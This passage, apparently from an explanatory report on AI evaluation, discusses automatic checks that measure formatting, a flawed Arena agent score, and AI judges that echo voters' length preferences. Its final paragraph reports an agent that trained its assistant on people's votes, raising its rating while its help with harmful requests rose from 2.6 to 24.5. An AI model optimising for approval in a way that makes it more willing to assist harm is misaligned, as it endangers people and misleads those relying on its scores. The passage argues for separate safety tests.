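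An automatic check can also measure the wrong thing. One science test used by Huang and colleagues required the last line of each answer to have a set form. One assistant left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers, so its score of 2.3 is a poor measure of its knowledge of science. Arena had a similar problem when it measured how AI agents handled failed computer commands. Its rules counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. The score also measured how quickly a model recovered from a failure, so a model that never failed got no credit. In October 2026 Arena changed the score and replaced the rules with an AI judge.

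AI judges are convenient, but they don't measure accuracy the way a distortion meter measures distortion. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures. In the experiment with ten agents, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates chat answers ranked the assistants almost exactly as the uncorrected human votes did (a correlation of 0.95). The judge is therefore a good substitute for the voters, but it also reproduces any preference they have for length. Scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, which have definite answers, showed no clear relationship with the votes.

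Accuracy and safety therefore need their own tests, even when a rating has been corrected for style. One agent in that experiment used people's votes to help train its assistant further. The assistant then gained 68 points relative to NVIDIA's in the corrected ratings, but its score on a test of how much useful help it gave with harmful requests also rose, from 2.6 to 24.5.
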